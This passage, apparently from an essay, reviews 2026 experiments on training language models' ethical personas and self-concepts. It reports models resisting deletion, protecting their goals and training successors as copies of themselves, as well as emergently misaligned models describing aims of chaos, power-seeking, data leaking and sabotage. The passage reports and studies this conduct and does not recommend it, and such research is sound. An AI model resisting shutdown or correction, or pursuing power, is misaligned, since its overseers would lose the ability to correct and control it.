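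Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether training on a few kinds of request could give a model a coherent ethical character. They started with Mistral 7B, a small model they had trained only to be helpful, which gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 test requests. They then trained copies on 1,000 examples each, half of them answers to dangerous requests, rewritten to fit one of four constitutions, which were based on consequentialism, duty, virtue and subordination to humans. Harmful answers fell to between 4.4% and 15.8%, or to between 9.5% and 35.8% when the dangerous requests in training were all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The broadly trained consequentialist model gave the utilitarian answer to 82% of questions about utilitarianism, but the duty-based answer to only 13% of questions about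 duty. For the duty-based model, the figures were 16% and 63%. The subordinate model's character was less clear because it hedged so much. These results suggest that developers can train fairly coherent characters with different values, but all four constitutions were benign. The experiment also doesn't test Velleman's theory, since a model could give consistent answers without aiming to understand itself.

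Models can also describe themselves as villains. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models misaligned through training on trivia, when asked what their mission would be if they had total agency, gave answers such as creating chaos and accumulating personal power. Models misaligned through training on code talked of leaking private information and sabotaging competitors. These self-descriptions fit bad conduct, so a villain could act consistently with them. But the training may have produced the conduct and the self-descriptions separately, in which case neither need guide the other.

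*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) reports an experiment that is more useful for this question, because it changed only what models said about themselves. Hao and Ho trained five open models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to, filtered to remove any statement of what the model wanted or ought to do. Some copies learned to say that they were their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Others learned to identify with a single running process, a family of models, a set of preferences or a goal. Hao and Ho then asked each copy to choose what to do in a series of imaginary situations.

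The copies tended to protect whatever they identified with. Those that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete them. Those that identified with their goal became only 8 points more likely to reject a new goal, but 46 points more likely to rank their goal first among the things to carry over to a new deployment. When asked to set up a more capable successor, the original models chose in 96% of cases to have it follow the human operator. The copies that identified with their goal chose this in only 46% of cases, and in 44% they chose to train the successor as a continuation of themselves.

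These were choices stated in single conversations, not attempts to act on them. Hao and Ho used one random seed and a small set of templated dialogues, and haven't tested whether the effects would survive further training. The copies may also have just inferred which answer fit the description they had learned. Still, it is striking that a description of what a model is could change what it chose to preserve. Velleman would expect roughly the same of someone with a new self-image.

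Hao and Ho deliberately described the goal in neutral terms. They told the model that it was its objective, whatever that objective might be. Nothing in that description would make a model less protective of making paperclips than of curing malaria, so the effect gives no reassurance that models would favour good goals. Bostrom thinks that an intelligent agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal. A machine that also thought of itself as a paperclip maker, and wanted to act in ways it could understand, would have a further reason to resist correction.
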